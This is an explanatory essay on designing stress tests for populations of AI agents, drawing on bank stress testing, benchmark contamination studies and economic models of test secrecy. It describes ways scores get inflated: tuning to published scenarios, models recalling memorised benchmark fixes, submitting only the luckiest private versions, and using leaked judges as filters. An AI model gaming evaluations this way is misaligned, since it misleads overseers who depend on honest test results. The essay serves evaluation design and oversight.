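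This looks like a strong case against publishing a model. Frame, Gerardi and Willen (2015), in *The Failure of Supervisory Stress Testing*, examined the part of the test's model that covered 30-year fixed-rate mortgages and found two main faults, each of which led the test to underestimate losses. The regulator had left the model's equations and parameters unchanged while the test was in force, and its scenario assumed too mild a fall in house prices.

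The companies had plenty of opportunity to tune to a public, unchanging model, but these two faults would have produced a bad forecast even if neither company had tried. The case is therefore better evidence of the danger of leaving a model unchanged than of deliberate gaming. Barr feared the same danger from the Federal Reserve's reform.

### Comparing one round with the next

Supervisors can look for tuning before a crisis by comparing successive rounds of testing. *Modeling Your Stress Away* (Niepmann and Stebunovs, 2018) compares the European Banking Authority's 2014 and 2016 tests. The authority sets the scenario, but banks project their losses with their own models, so a bank can improve its result by changing its model instead of its loans.

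The two economists estimated how much of the change in each bank's projected losses came from the new scenario, from changes in its portfolio, and from changes in its models. Banks that would have lost the most from the new scenario, had their models stayed the same, had the largest reductions in projected losses from model changes. These reductions were larger at banks that relied more on their own models to set capital requirements.

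Honest improvements would not obviously produce this pattern, but they could. If a bank's old model overstated losses in one country, and the new scenario was especially severe there, correcting the model would greatly reduce projected losses just when the scenario would have raised them. The pattern is good evidence that model changes offset the scenario, but weaker evidence of why any particular bank made them.

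Glasserman and Tangirala (2015) studied the American test, in which the Fed runs the models, in *Are the Federal Reserve's Stress Test Results Predictable?* They found that projected losses in 2013 and 2014 were almost perfectly correlated across the banks that took part in both years. Results under different scenarios in the same year were also highly correlated. A bank could therefore have predicted much of its relative position without seeing the Fed's equations.

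Predictable results make tuning easier but do not show that anyone has done it. Banks' loan books change slowly, so an accurate test should produce somewhat similar results from year to year.

With AI agents, the supervisor can make a cleaner comparison, because it can run an old version again. Suppose it keeps last year's version of an agent and tests both versions on 500 of last year's scenarios, which are now public, and on 500 new ones:

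| | Last year's scenarios | New scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Last year's version | 70% passed | 70% passed |
| This year's version | 90% passed | 74% passed |

The developer has improved the agent by 20 points on the public scenarios but only 4 on the new ones. The developer built the old version before either set was published, and that version did equally well on both, so a difference in difficulty probably doesn't explain the gap. The other 16 points probably come from tuning, deliberate or accidental. The comparison works only if the other agents in the simulation stay the same throughout, because a change in a rival's agent could produce the same pattern.

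### Calculating the public-hidden gap

A supervisor without an old version can still compare an agent's score on published scenarios with its score on held-out ones of equal difficulty. The difference is the public-hidden gap. The Concordia contest for cooperative AI agents has scored entrants on held-out scenarios.

Suppose an agent passes 90 of 100 published variants and 72 of 100 held-out variants. Its gap is 18 percentage points. Some of this could be luck, so the supervisor calculates a standard error, which measures how much the gap would typically vary if it repeated the test with other variants:

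standard error = √(0.90 × 0.10 / 100 + 0.72 × 0.28 / 100) = 0.054, or 5.4 points

The 95 per cent confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the gap:

18 ± 1.96 × 5.4 = 7.4 to 28.6 points

The interval excludes zero, so luck alone is unlikely to explain the gap. But the true gap could be anywhere from a modest 8 points to a very large 28.

The calculation assumes that the two sets are equally hard. Suppose instead that the held-out outages last longer, and that an untuned agent would pass 90 per cent of the published variants but only 80 per cent of the held-out ones. Difficulty then accounts for 10 of the 18 points. Even if the supervisor knew the effect of difficulty exactly, the interval around the remaining 8 points would run from about −3 to 19, so the results would no longer be convincing evidence of tuning. If the held-out set were easier than the published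 one, the calculation would understate the tuning.

One remedy is to write all 200 variants first and choose at random which 100 to publish. The two sets can still differ by chance, but the supervisor can calculate how often a given difference would arise. The agent failed 38 of the 200 variants. If publication had not affected its results, a random split would divide those failures at least as unevenly as 10 and 28 only about once in 500 times.

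Random splitting is harder to maintain from year to year. Neal (2013), in *Information Economics and Education Policy*, points out that comparing one year's school test with the next requires repeating at least some questions. The repeated questions put the results on a common scale, but schools can also coach students on them. A supervisor who repeats old scenarios to measure difficulty has the same problem.

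Closely related variants also provide less evidence than the same number of unrelated ones. Suppose the published variants come from 10 scenario families and the held-out ones from 10 others, with 10 variants from each family. If an agent tends to pass or fail variants in the same family together, with a correlation of 0.3 between their results, the standard error nearly doubles, to 10.4 points. The interval then runs from about −2 to 38, so luck could again explain the difference.

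A supervisor needs a large test to detect a small gap. With 100 variants in each set, scores of 90 and 85 per cent give a confidence interval for the gap of about −4 to 14 points. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a true gap of 5 points, the supervisor would need nearly 700 variants in each set.

Testing many developers makes a false alarm more likely. If none of the 12 had tuned, and their results were independent, there would still be about a 26 per cent chance that at least one agent's interval lay entirely above zero. The supervisor should therefore retest an agent on fresh scenarios before accusing its developer of tuning.

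### What the gap has looked like in machine learning

For a time, the best evidence suggested that machine-learning developers overfitted much less than theory had led people to fear. Kaggle, a platform for machine-learning contests, divides each contest's test data into a public and a private part. Contestants see their public score throughout the contest and can keep adjusting their entries to improve it, but the private score determines the winner.

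Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues compared the two scores in 120 contests with at least 1,000 entries each (*A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning*, 2019) and found few signs of substantial overfitting. In most of the 34 contests scored by simple accuracy, the average gap was within 2 percentage points of zero, and it was positive about as often as negative. Even among the top tenth of entries, the gap was typically below 1 point.

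Five of the 34 contests had larger gaps, but the gaps probably had other causes. The largest was in a contest that had not split its data at random, so the two parts were not comparable. The other contests had test sets that were very small or effectively small. One had about 4,000 recordings, but from only seven people. A supervisor who uses many variants of a few scenario families could easily make the same mistake.

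Kaggle's contestants knew much less about the private part of the test set than today's developers may know about a test. They saw only each entry's score on the public part, never the correct answers. A foundation model may already have been trained on both the questions and the answers.

In *AI Competitions Provide the Gold Standard for Empirical Rigor in GenAI Evaluation*, Sculley, Cukierski and colleagues (2025) accept the earlier finding but argue that leakage is now the main danger. Every major language model they tested showed detailed knowledge of Kaggle's standard test datasets. They recommend treating a test as leaked as soon as anyone shares it online or sends it to a model. Most of them work for Kaggle, and they recommend contests like Kaggle's as the solution, but other sources support their warning about leakage.

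Some of that support comes from fresh tests. For *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, Zhang and colleagues (2024) had people write more than 1,000 new problems to match GSM8K, a public set of school mathematics questions. They compared the two sets on measures such as how often people solved the problems and how many steps the solutions took. Some models scored up to 8 percentage points lower on the new problems, while the leading models of the time showed little sign of overfitting. If the new problems had been harder, the leading models should have lost points too. Models with larger gaps also tended to be better at reproducing the public questions, which suggests they had seen those questions in training.

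*SWE-Bench Pro* (Deng and colleagues, 2025), a more recent comparison of programming skill, is harder to interpret. It includes one set of tasks from public software projects and another from start-ups' private code. GPT-5 solved about 23 per cent of the public tasks and about 15 per cent of the private ones. The difference could come from exposure to the public code, but the private code may also be harder to work with. Without a way to adjust for difficulty, researchers cannot attribute the gap of about 8 points to tuning.

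### Looking for signs that a model has seen the answers

When investigators have no matched held-out set, they can look for direct evidence that a model has seen the test. OpenAI did this for SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming tasks from public software projects, each with a known fix.

In OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), researchers gave GPT-5 each task and its correct fix. GPT-5 questioned three other models, one each from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, for up to 15 turns to find out what they remembered. Another model judged how much each answer revealed, and researchers checked that GPT-5 had not given the solution away. All three models could reproduce an original fix, or exact details of a problem, for at least some tasks.

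OpenAI found another clue when GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that the company had identified as almost impossible. Engineers reviewed 138 tasks that an earlier OpenAI model had often failed, and found serious flaws in 59.4 per cent of them, such as a check that required a function name the task never mentioned. One of the 31 tasks required a parameter missing from its description, and GPT-5.2's written reasoning showed that it recalled the parameter from the software's release notes.

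A supervisor could adapt this idea by including a scenario in which an agent can do well only if it already knows something the scenario does not reveal. Success would be suspicious, though a single success might be a lucky guess.

This kind of evidence shows that a model has seen the test tasks, but not how much that raised its score, because the model may remember a fix to a problem it could have solved anyway. OpenAI reports that models were more likely to solve tasks they had seen, but it doesn't give the gap between scores on public and hidden tasks. OpenAI has stopped reporting results on the benchmark, and Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page now labels it "Flawed".

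*Benchmarking is Broken* (Wohnig, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) cites an audit that used a simpler memory test. Researchers hid answers from MMLU, a widely used multiple-choice test, and GPT-4 filled them in correctly 57 per cent of the time. Like OpenAI's probes, this method can reveal that a model has memorised text, but it would not detect that a developer had trained an agent on new scenarios closely resembling those in the test.

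### Training for the test, or picking the luckiest version

In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) found two ways for developers to raise their scores on Chatbot Arena, which should be difficult to tune to because it has no fixed set of questions. Members of the public write their own questions, compare two anonymous models' answers and vote for the better one. The site ranks the models from these votes.

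Developers can tune a model to the Arena rankings by training it on conversations from the site. The researchers trained versions of a model on the same amount of data but varied the share that came from Arena conversations. As that share rose from zero to 70 per cent, the model's win rate on ArenaHard, a test that closely tracks the Arena rankings, rose from 23.5 to 49.9 per cent. It improved little on other tasks. This is unusually direct evidence of tuning, because the researchers changed the training themselves and measured the gain both on the target test and elsewhere. The experiment shows how much a developer could gain by training this way, but it doesn't show how many developers did so.

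The other way requires no training. Some companies could test several versions of a model privately and publish only the best result. Singh and colleagues counted 27 private versions from Meta in the run-up to its Llama 4 release.

The researchers tested how much luck could affect a score by submitting two identical copies of one model without telling the site's operators. The copies scored 1,052 and 1,069, and four other models ranked between them. Each score had a margin of error of about 20 points, so chance could easily explain the difference. A developer allowed to discard the lower score would therefore benefit from luck. Most of the researchers worked at Cohere, which competes with the companies they criticise, but the experiment with identical copies does not rely on any claim about those companies' motives.

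The effect could be large in a supervisory test. Suppose a developer tries 10 versions of an agent, each on a separate random set of 100 scenarios, and every version would pass 80 per cent of scenarios in the long run. The best score will be about 86 per cent on average, but the version that earned it will score about 80 per cent on a fresh set. This 6-point gap appears even though the developer changed nothing to suit the scenarios. The supervisor can remove the advantage by scoring only one version from each developer, or by ignoring the trial scores and testing the chosen version on a fresh set.

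A company can also use a different version of its agent for each test. *The Benchmark Trap* (Branford and Kraft, 2026) quotes Yann LeCun, Meta's former chief AI scientist, as saying that the Llama 4 results "were fudged a little bit" and that the team used different models for different benchmarks. Each score could then be genuine even though no single version performed as well as the full set of results implied. A supervisor can check for this by confirming that the version running in the market is the one that took every part of the test.

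## Choosing what to publish and what to keep secret

Catching developers who have tuned their agents to the test takes extra testing and often leaves the supervisor unsure. A supervisor can also discourage tuning beforehand by limiting what developers know about the test. But developers who don't know what to prepare for may not prepare at all, or may make their agents too cautious to be of much use. Economists have worked out when each danger is greater, though mostly with mathematical models rather than evidence from real tests.

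### Whether to announce the tested families

Lazear (2004), in *Speeding, Tax Fraud, and Teaching to the Test*, compared exams to speed traps. A city has too few police to patrol every road. If it keeps their positions secret, drivers weigh the benefit of speeding against the fine and the chance of meeting an officer. They slow down everywhere if that chance is high enough. Otherwise they speed everywhere, and the city would do better to announce where the police are, because drivers will at least slow down there. The California Highway Patrol did something similar on the July 4 weekend of 2004, announcing that it would look for drunk drivers on the 250 miles of Interstate 80 between San Francisco and the Nevada border.

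The supervisor of the 12 developers' agents has the same problem, since it can test only 8 of its 40 scenario families in a year. Suppose a developer pays a penalty of 100 (in thousands of dollars, say) for each tested family that its agent is unprepared for. If the draw is secret and random, each family has a one-in-five chance of coming up, so the expected penalty for ignoring a family is:

100 × 8 / 40 = 20

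If preparing an agent costs 15 per family, the developer saves money by preparing for all 40. If it costs 30, preparing for none and accepting the penalties is cheaper. If the supervisor announces the 8 families, the penalty for ignoring any one of them becomes a certain 100, so the developer prepares for those 8 and ignores the other 32.

Lazear's general rule is that announcing the tested items is better than a fully secret draw when:

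penalty × share of items tested < cost of preparing for one item < penalty

Developers whose costs fall below this range prepare for every family when the tests are secret, while those with costs above it prepare for none under either policy. The supervisor can also avoid the choice by spending more on testing. Testing 13 families instead of 8 would raise the expected penalty to 32.5, enough to make a developer with a cost of 30 prepare for all 40.

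Lazear also considers a middle course, in which the authority announces a shortlist and draws the test from it at random. With 8 tests spread over a shortlist of 26 families, the expected penalty is about 31. The number of families a developer prepares for then depends on its costs:

| Cost of preparing for one family | Secret draw from all 40 | Secret draw from a shortlist of 26 | The 8 tested families announced |
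|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 40 | 26 | 8 |
| 30 | 0 | 26 | 8 |
| 95 | 0 | 0 | 8 |

Full announcement is the best policy only when preparation costs nearly as much as the penalty. When preparation costs 30, developers prepare more than three times as many families under the shortlist as under full announcement.

The choice is harder when developers have different costs. If six of the 12 can prepare for a family at a cost of 15 and the other six at 30, the shortlist leads to 312 preparations (12 × 26), compared with 240 from the fully secret draw (6 × 40). If nine developers have the lower cost, the secret draw leads to 360, which is more than the shortlist.

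Lazear uses this reasoning to explain why young children know which ten words will be on Friday's spelling test, while graduate students may know only the general subject of an exam. Learning takes the child more effort. A supervisor might likewise announce a short list of scenario families while stress testing is new to developers, and lengthen it as preparation becomes easier.

The number of failures a test finds is a poor guide to which policy works better. At a cost of 30, a secret draw catches all 12 developers unprepared in all 8 tested families, for 96 failures, while an announced test finds none but leaves the agents better prepared. Lazear describes the same conflict in tax collection. A tax office with few auditors raises more money from secret audits, because it collects penalties, but prevents more fraud by announcing which items it will check.

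In the model, preparing for one item does not reduce the work of preparing for the next. In practice, some rules help in several families, such as the earlier rule about missing payment confirmations. This overlap makes broad preparation easier, which strengthens the case for a secret draw.

A more serious difficulty is that Lazear assumes a student who prepares for an announced question learns the material, whereas a developer may be able to tune its agent to the announced scenario instead. If the supervisor announces when the payment outage will happen, a special rule for those minutes might cost 2, while real preparation costs 30. The supervisor can avoid this by announcing the family of scenarios and keeping their details secret.

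### Whether to reveal the scoring model

A developer that has the scoring model can find out its agent's result before the test. *Model Secrecy and Stress Tests* (Leitner and Williams, 2020) analyses how this affects banks. In the paper's model, a bank chooses between a safe asset and a risky one. The bank knows exactly what the risky asset would be worth in a crisis, but the regulator has only its own model's estimate, which may be wrong. The bank always prefers the risky asset because other people bear part of the harm in a crisis, but society benefits from the risk only if the asset would hold enough of its value.

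Events then follow in this order:

1. The regulator sets a pass mark and decides whether to reveal its estimate.
2. The bank chooses an asset.
3. The regulator runs the test. The safe asset always passes, and the risky one passes if the estimate reaches the pass mark.
4. A bank that fails has to switch to the safe asset and bears an extra cost, such as a fall in its share price.

If the regulator reveals its estimate, the bank can game the test by taking the risk whenever it will pass, even if it knows that the estimate is too high. If the estimate is secret, the bank has to judge its chance of passing from what it knows about the asset, since a better asset is more likely to pass. It then avoids the worst risks, but if failing would hurt it badly, it also avoids some risks that would benefit society.

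Numbers make the trade-off easier to see. In an example from the paper, a safe asset always pays $1, and a risky one pays $2 in normal times and *w* in a crisis, where *w* is between 0 and $1. Let the probability of a crisis be 0.2 and the loss to the rest of society in a crisis $3.50. Compared with the safe asset, the expected gains from taking the risk are:

bank's gain = 0.8 × 2 + 0.2*w* − 1 = 0.6 + 0.2*w*

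society's gain = bank's gain − 0.2 × 3.5 = 0.2*w* − 0.1

The bank gains whatever *w* is, but society gains only if *w* is above 0.5. Assume also that every value of *w* from 0 to 1 is equally likely, and that the regulator's model passes the risky asset with probability *w*. An asset worth 90 cents in a crisis would pass 90 per cent of the time, and one worth 10 cents would pass 10 per cent of the time.

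Under disclosure, the bank takes every risk that will pass. Society's average gain is the average of *w* × (0.2*w* − 0.1) over all values of *w*, which is 0.0167, or 1.67 cents per dollar invested. Under secrecy, the bank takes the risk only if:

*w* × (0.6 + 0.2*w*) ≥ (1 − *w*) × cost of failing

If failing costs the bank 0.7, it takes the risk when *w* is at least 0.5, which is also the best threshold for society, and society's average gain rises to 0.0208. If failing costs 5, the bank takes the risk only when *w* is at least 0.87. Society then misses out on many good risks, and its average gain is only 0.0109. The two policies do equally well when failing costs 2.25, and disclosure is better when failing costs more.

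This comparison keeps the difficulty of the test fixed. Leitner and Williams prove that if the regulator can choose any pass mark, the best secret test always beats the best disclosed one. For example, the regulator could keep its model secret but pass three-quarters of the risky assets that would otherwise fail. A bank that stands to lose 5 still has reason to be careful, because even a small chance of that loss matters, but it now takes risks down to a *w* of 0.51. Society's gain rises to 0.0240, compared with the 0.0250 that a regulator could achieve if it knew *w* itself.

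| Policy | Risks the bank takes | Society's average gain |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosure | Any that will pass | 0.0167 |
| Secrecy, failing costs 0.7 | *w* of 0.50 or more | 0.0208 |
| Secrecy, failing costs 5 | *w* of 0.87 or more | 0.0109 |
| Secrecy with an easier test, failing costs 5 | *w* of 0.51 or more | 0.0240 |

If secrecy makes banks too cautious and the regulator cannot make the test easier, it can also reveal part of its model's results by warning banks about the assets the model rates worst. A bank that receives no warning can then be more confident of passing. In the example with a failure cost of 5, warning banks in advance of 86 per cent of failures would restore society's gain to 0.0208.

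If secrecy leaves banks too reckless, the regulator can instead tell them when its model rates an asset especially highly. Leitner and Williams call this a "green light" in their August 2020 summary of the paper. A bank that doesn't get one infers that the model probably rates the asset lower, and becomes more careful. But a bank with a green light will take the risk even if its own information suggests it shouldn't.

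When the regulator can set both the pass mark and the amount of disclosure, the right combination depends on how much failing costs banks. If it costs them a lot, Leitner and Williams recommend an easy test and complete secrecy. If it costs them little, a hard test with some green lights can be better. The journal version, Leitner and Williams (2023), adds that some disclosure may be best when capital shortfalls do little damage, since gaming then does less harm.

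Secrecy works less well when one pass mark must suit very different banks. Suppose failing costs half the banks 0.1 and the other half 50. Under the original secret test, the first half takes almost any risk and the second almost none, and society gains an average of 0.0095. If the regulator passes 97 per cent of the assets that would have failed, the cautious banks behave almost ideally, but the reckless ones take every risk and nearly always pass, so the average gain rises only to 0.0126. Disclosure achieves 0.0167 with both kinds of bank, because a bank that already knows its result has no reason to fear failing.

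### What this means for agent developers

Developers face a similar choice when they decide how much freedom to give an agent. A cautious buying agent might ask a person to approve every order during a disruption. A bolder one might find new suppliers by itself, which could keep goods moving or make a shortage worse. The developer has the agent's logs and its own test results, so it probably knows better than the supervisor which outcome to expect.

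If the supervisor publishes its scoring model and the model overrates the bolder version, the developer can release that version despite bad results in its own tests. Keeping the model secret gives the developer a reason to take those results seriously. But a start-up with a single product might then abandon a useful bold version because one failed test could ruin the company, while a large company that sells agents as a sideline might risk releasing it. If the 12 developers differ that much, the case for publishing the model is stronger.

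The case for secrecy also depends on how well developers understand their agents. Leitner and Williams assume that the bank has perfect private knowledge of its asset, and secrecy helps in their model because it makes the bank act on that knowledge. A developer that can't predict its agent's behaviour in a crisis better than the supervisor can has no such knowledge, so secrecy would mainly make it more nervous.

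Disclosure and secrecy also affect how much developers try to learn about risk. A bank that sees the regulator's estimate has no reason to pay for its own, since its choice will depend only on whether it passes. Secrecy can give it a reason, but Leitner and Williams point out that predicting the regulator's verdict may be cheaper than measuring the real risk, in which case secrecy could lead banks to spend money on predictions. A market in consultants who claim to know the supervisor's scoring model would be a sign that this had happened with AI agents.

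### Whether to hide the weights

A supervisor can publish everything its scoring model measures but hide how much each measurement will count. The idea dates back to at least 1830, when Jeremy Bentham argued that if civil service candidates did not know which parts of a subject an exam would cover, they would have to study all of it.

*Gaming and strategic opacity in incentive provision* (Ederer, Holden and Meyer, 2018) models when it helps to keep incentives secret. An employer wants a worker to put effort into two tasks, but doesn't know which one the worker finds easier. If both tasks earn the same known rate, the worker does only the easier one. Paying more for the harder task would solve the problem if the employer knew which it was. Letting the worker choose between two contracts doesn't help, because he will pick the one that pays more for the task he finds easy. The employer can do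 better by committing to a coin toss that decides which task will pay more, and revealing the outcome only after the work is done.

A developer might have 100 hours to prepare an agent for payment outages and false price data. Each hour adds one point in the outage scenarios, but only 0.8 in the price scenarios, which the developer knows less about. If the score is the sum of points from both, the developer spends all its time on outages and gets 100 points.

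If a coin toss decides which of the two results counts, and the supervisor doubles that result, a developer that works only on outages gets either 200 points or none. One that divides its time to earn about 44 points on each gets about 89 for certain. The gamble has a higher average, but a developer that dislikes risk will prefer the certain score, and its agent will be ready for both outages and false prices. If an hour on false prices earned only 0.25 points, equal scores on both would guarantee just 40 points, and more developers would gamble.

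The disadvantage of hidden weights is that they expose the worker to more risk, for which he will want higher pay. Ederer and colleagues show that openness is better if the employer already knows which task the worker finds easier, if the worker does not mind risk enough to do both tasks, or if the employer doesn't care enough about balance. They also identify conditions in which hidden weights beat every open contract they consider:

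- the worker only slightly prefers one task to the other;
- he strongly dislikes risk, and the measurements of his work contain little error;
- the measurements contain little error, or the errors affect both tasks in much the same way.

A large company with many products may not mind the risk of one bad score, so hidden weights would influence it less than they would a small developer. A supervisor also needs enough scenarios in each family to measure performance accurately. Otherwise, random variation in the scenarios adds to the risk from the coin toss.

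A simpler solution may be for the supervisor to announce that only an agent's worse result will count. In the example, the developer would then aim for 44 points on each kind of scenario, even without secrecy. The Fed's new rule for its two market shocks works this way. Ederer and colleagues' analysis excludes such rules because it covers only payments that rise in a straight line with each result. They chose that limit partly because more complicated contracts can be hard to understand, but counting only the worse result isn't.

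### When a private test measures something else

In these models, a hidden test measures the same thing as a public one. Dave, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem*, examined what might happen if it doesn't. They simulated a market with six AI companies, 51 groups of customers, a regulator, investors, news media and an organisation that publishes benchmark scores. Each simulation lasted 40 rounds, each representing a month. Language models decided how the companies, investors and regulator would act in one set of runs, and fixed rules did so in another.

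The simulated companies had six abilities, including reasoning, coding and safety. Each of 13 benchmarks weighted these abilities differently, as did each group of customers. The researchers compared a company's score on a benchmark with the satisfaction of the customers whose needs most resembled what the benchmark measured. The gap between the two shows how far a score misleads customers, while the public-hidden gap compares two scores.

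When the researchers made all the benchmarks private, the gap shrank on 10 of the 13 but widened on the other three, which tested clinical reasoning, legal reasoning and instruction following. The gap on those three widened in all ten pairs of runs with language models. In the runs with fixed rules, the gap shrank on nine benchmarks and widened on four.

The cause was that the public and private versions measured different things. The clinical benchmark was mainly supposed to measure knowledge, but its private version gave more credit for reasoning, in which the simulated companies were stronger. Suppose an agent scores 50 for knowledge and 80 for reasoning. If the weights are 65 and 35 per cent, its overall score is 60.5. If they are 45 and 55 per cent, its score rises to 66.5, although the agent is no better at answering medical questions.

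The researchers also ran a version in which private benchmarks used the same weights as public ones. The consistent pattern disappeared, and each benchmark's gap widened in 40 to 70 per cent of runs. In this simulation, whether a private test helped depended mostly on how its contents differed from the public test's. A supervisor could reduce that risk by drawing its published and hidden scenarios from the same pool.

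The simulation cannot show how often real private tests have this problem, because Dave and colleagues chose the benchmarks' weights themselves. They present the results as hypotheses for others to test. They did not instruct the simulated companies to target the hidden weights, which a determined developer might try to do. In the runs with fixed rules, nearly all the change came from rescoring the same abilities, and very little came from companies changing what they worked on. The experiment is therefore better evidence about mismatched tests than about whether secrecy discourages tuning.

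### How a published test can make agents fail alike

Publishing a test can also make agents more alike. For example, all 12 developers might adopt the same rule to stop buying once prices move by 5 per cent.

Leitner and Williams raise this concern about a change the Fed made in 2019, when it began to show how its models would treat certain hypothetical loan portfolios. A bank can predict the test result for a portfolio like one of these, but not for its own more unusual lending, so it has a reason to move towards the Fed's examples. If many banks do so, a shock to those loans will hit them all at once. The argument is theoretical, and Leitner and Williams do not measure whether banks' portfolios have become more alike.

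If the supervisor also published an example of the behaviour that earns full marks, developers would have similar reasons to copy it, because copying would be the easiest way to prepare. They may also hire the same consultants or train their agents on the same published solutions. The developers' agents could then respond alike in situations the example didn't cover.

As with a shared foundation model, tests of individual agents might not reveal the problem. For example, each of the 12 agents might fail in 10 per cent of unfamiliar scenarios. If their failures are independent, an average of 1.2 agents fail per scenario, and six or more fail together only about once in 1,850 scenarios. If all 12 have copied the same solution and fail in the same scenarios, the average is still 1.2, but all 12 agents in the market fail together in one scenario out of 10.

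Developers may still build agents that behave alike when the scenarios are secret. In Leitner and Williams's model, cautious banks all choose the safe asset when they can't predict the result of a risky one. Similarly, worried developers might all build agents that stop trading at the first sign of trouble, which would leave sellers without buyers.

The supervisor can make the agents less likely to become alike by publishing several examples from each scenario family that call for different responses, and by not publishing a model answer. It can also check how much the agents' failures overlap in held-out scenarios from year to year. If the overlap grows, preparation may have made the agents more alike, although a new foundation model shared by several developers could have the same effect.

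### Dividing the test into public and secret parts

A supervisor doesn't have to choose between publishing the whole test and hiding all of it. The Fed publishes both its scenarios and its models in advance, but other combinations are possible:

| What the supervisor could publish before the test | Reasons to publish it | Reasons to keep it secret |
|---|---|---|
| The aims, including what a pass means | Developers and the public can interpret the results, and there is little to tune to | Few, though aims alone give developers little guidance |
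| The scenario families | Developers know which dangers to prepare for | Developers may ignore dangers that are not on the list |
| Sample scenarios | Developers learn the format and can find faults in the simulation, and the supervisor can measure the public-hidden gap | Developers may tune to the samples or copy the same solution |
| The scoring model | Developers can challenge specific errors and have less reason to be excessively cautious | Developers can calculate their results in advance and exploit the model's mistakes |
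| The draw | Developers prepare for at least the tested families when preparation is expensive | Developers have no reason to prepare for the other families |

For the 12 developers, the supervisor could reasonably start by publishing the aims, the scenario families and a few varied samples, while keeping the draw and the details of the test scenarios secret until after use. If preparation proved too expensive, the supervisor could announce a shortlist. The hardest decision is how much of the scoring model to publish, because the right answer depends on how much developers know about their agents and how differently a failure would affect them. The supervisor could publish what the model measures but keep the software that makes the judgements secret.

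MLCommons, a non-profit association that develops AI benchmarks, already divides a test in roughly this way. Its AILuminate benchmark checks whether chatbots give harmful answers to prompts about 12 hazards, such as violent crime, self-harm and breaches of privacy. *AILUMINATE* (Ghosh, Luger and colleagues, 2025) describes a practice set and an official set, each with 12,000 English prompts, 1,000 for each hazard. MLCommons drew both sets at random from the same collection.

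Developers use the practice set to find problems, and only the secret official set counts towards a grade. On its website, MLCommons describes all 12,000 practice prompts as public, but according to its launch announcement, anyone who wants more than a free 10 per cent sample has to ask for them. MLCommons also holds prompts in reserve so that it can replace some in the official set and watch for overfitting.

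The scoring model is partly public as well. Developers can see the definitions of acceptable and unacceptable answers and the boundaries between the five grades. For the top grade, no more than 0.1 per cent of answers (12 in 12,000) may break the rules. But MLCommons keeps secret the exact language models that judge the answers, the data it used to train them and the way it combines their verdicts. With those details, a developer could use the judges as a filter on its own chatbot. The chatbot could then get a perfect score and still give harmful answers that the judges fail to recognise.

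MLCommons backs up the secrecy with rules. It discourages any technique likely to raise a score without an equivalent gain in safety. For example, a developer may not study the listed hazards and train its chatbot to refuse questions about those topics. The system a developer advertises must also be the one that was tested. MLCommons can permanently ban a system from the benchmark if its developer breaks these rules, even by accident.

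The random split avoids the mismatch in Dave and colleagues' simulation. But both sets cover the same 12 hazards with the same kinds of prompt, so the hidden set would not expose narrow preparation, like the parallel form in the school-test study. To detect such preparation, a supervisor could leave a few whole scenario families out of its published list. AILuminate also tests one chatbot at a time, with a single question and answer, so it cannot show how agents would affect each other.

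## Building a pool of scenarios and drawing from it

A secret draw offers little protection if the pool is small or repetitive, because developers can then prepare narrowly for everything in it. The supervisor of the 12 developers' agents has to define its 40 scenario families, write a generator for each, discard bad variants, set the odds of selection and make the draw. Afterwards, it has to replace the scenarios developers have learned with new ones.

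### From harms to scenarios

The supervisor can begin with the harms it wants to prevent and work back to events that might cause them. An agent might pay twice for the same order, for example, because of a lost confirmation, a duplicated message or a faulty clock. Each of these causes can become a family of scenarios.

Scenarios can also be generated from written rules. *Toward Pre-Deployment Assurance for Enterprise AI Agents* (Tuan and Sanyal, 2026) describes software that reads a formal description of an industry's regulations. For each rule, it generates at least one scenario in which the agent should apply the rule and one in which it should detect a breach. If the rule contains a number, such as the $10,000 threshold in US anti-money-laundering law, the software adds cases just above and just below it. It then removes duplicates.

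In a pilot study, Tuan and Sanyal tested this method against others, generating 1,800 scenarios in all and checking them against 125 regulatory requirements. Their method covered 48.3 per cent of the requirements, while scenarios built around invented users covered 33.1 per cent. Its lead over asking a language model for scenarios was too small to be statistically reliable. It left more than half the requirements untested, so a supervisor using such software would still need people to look for gaps. Rules also tend to address one firm at a time, so they are a poor guide to how a whole population of agents might fail.

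Once the supervisor has a family of scenarios, it writes a generator, a program that fills in the details. A generator for payment outages might choose from 24 starting times, 10 lengths, 5 shares of payments affected and 4 kinds of faulty confirmation, which makes 4,800 variants. Some will be implausible, such as a two-day outage that starts an hour before the simulation ends. Simple rules can remove the obvious cases, but people have to judge the rest.

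In *Implicit Intelligence*, Sirdeshmukh and Wetter (2026), of the data company Labelbox, used a stricter process to build 205 scenarios about needs that users leave unstated, such as keeping private comments out of a forwarded email. One language model wrote a scenario and another attempted it. Each time the second model succeeded, the first made the scenario harder, up to a limit. A human author then revised the scenario, and two experts independently checked that an agent could discover what it needed to know, that most people would share the expectation, and that the pass conditions were objective. Everyone had to agree. The researchers kept a scenario only if at least one leading model failed it and at least one got full marks.

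That last rule helps to compare models, but it could mislead a supervisor of agent populations. A scenario that every agent fails may be impossible, or it may expose the joint failure the supervisor is looking for. The supervisor should check whether a solution exists, perhaps by having a person play the agent's part, and keep the scenario if one does. A scenario that every agent passes alone might still go badly when all of them respond at once.

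Selecting for difficulty also changes what the scores mean. The best model in Sirdeshmukh and Wetter's test passed 48.3 per cent of scenarios, but they had thrown out every scenario that all the models passed. The figure therefore can't be used to estimate how often the model would fail in ordinary use.

### What to vary when many agents interact

A generator for a single agent only has to vary the event. In a population, the same event can have very different effects depending on when it happens, who trades with whom, and how the other agents behave.

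| What the supervisor varies | Examples in the simulated market | Narrow preparation this can expose |
|---|---|---|
| The shock | A payment outage, false prices, a supplier's failure | A rule written for one kind of event |
| Its timing | Before trading opens, halfway through an order, during recovery from another shock | A rule tied to a particular hour |
| The network of contacts | Each buyer deals with many sellers, or all depend on one | Reliance on a particular trading partner |
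| The other agents | Rivals' current agents, older versions, agents written by the supervisor | A response that works only against familiar rivals |

The network of who buys from whom can matter more than the size of the shock. In a market with six buyers and six sellers, the failure of one seller removes a sixth of each buyer's supply if every buyer divides its orders equally among the sellers, but all of it if every buyer orders only from that seller. An agent that coped well in the first case may not cope in the second.

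Changing all four things at once produces the most surprising tests, but if an agent fails one, the supervisor can't tell which change caused the failure. It can then restore the familiar conditions one at a time, rerunning the scenario each time, to look for the cause.

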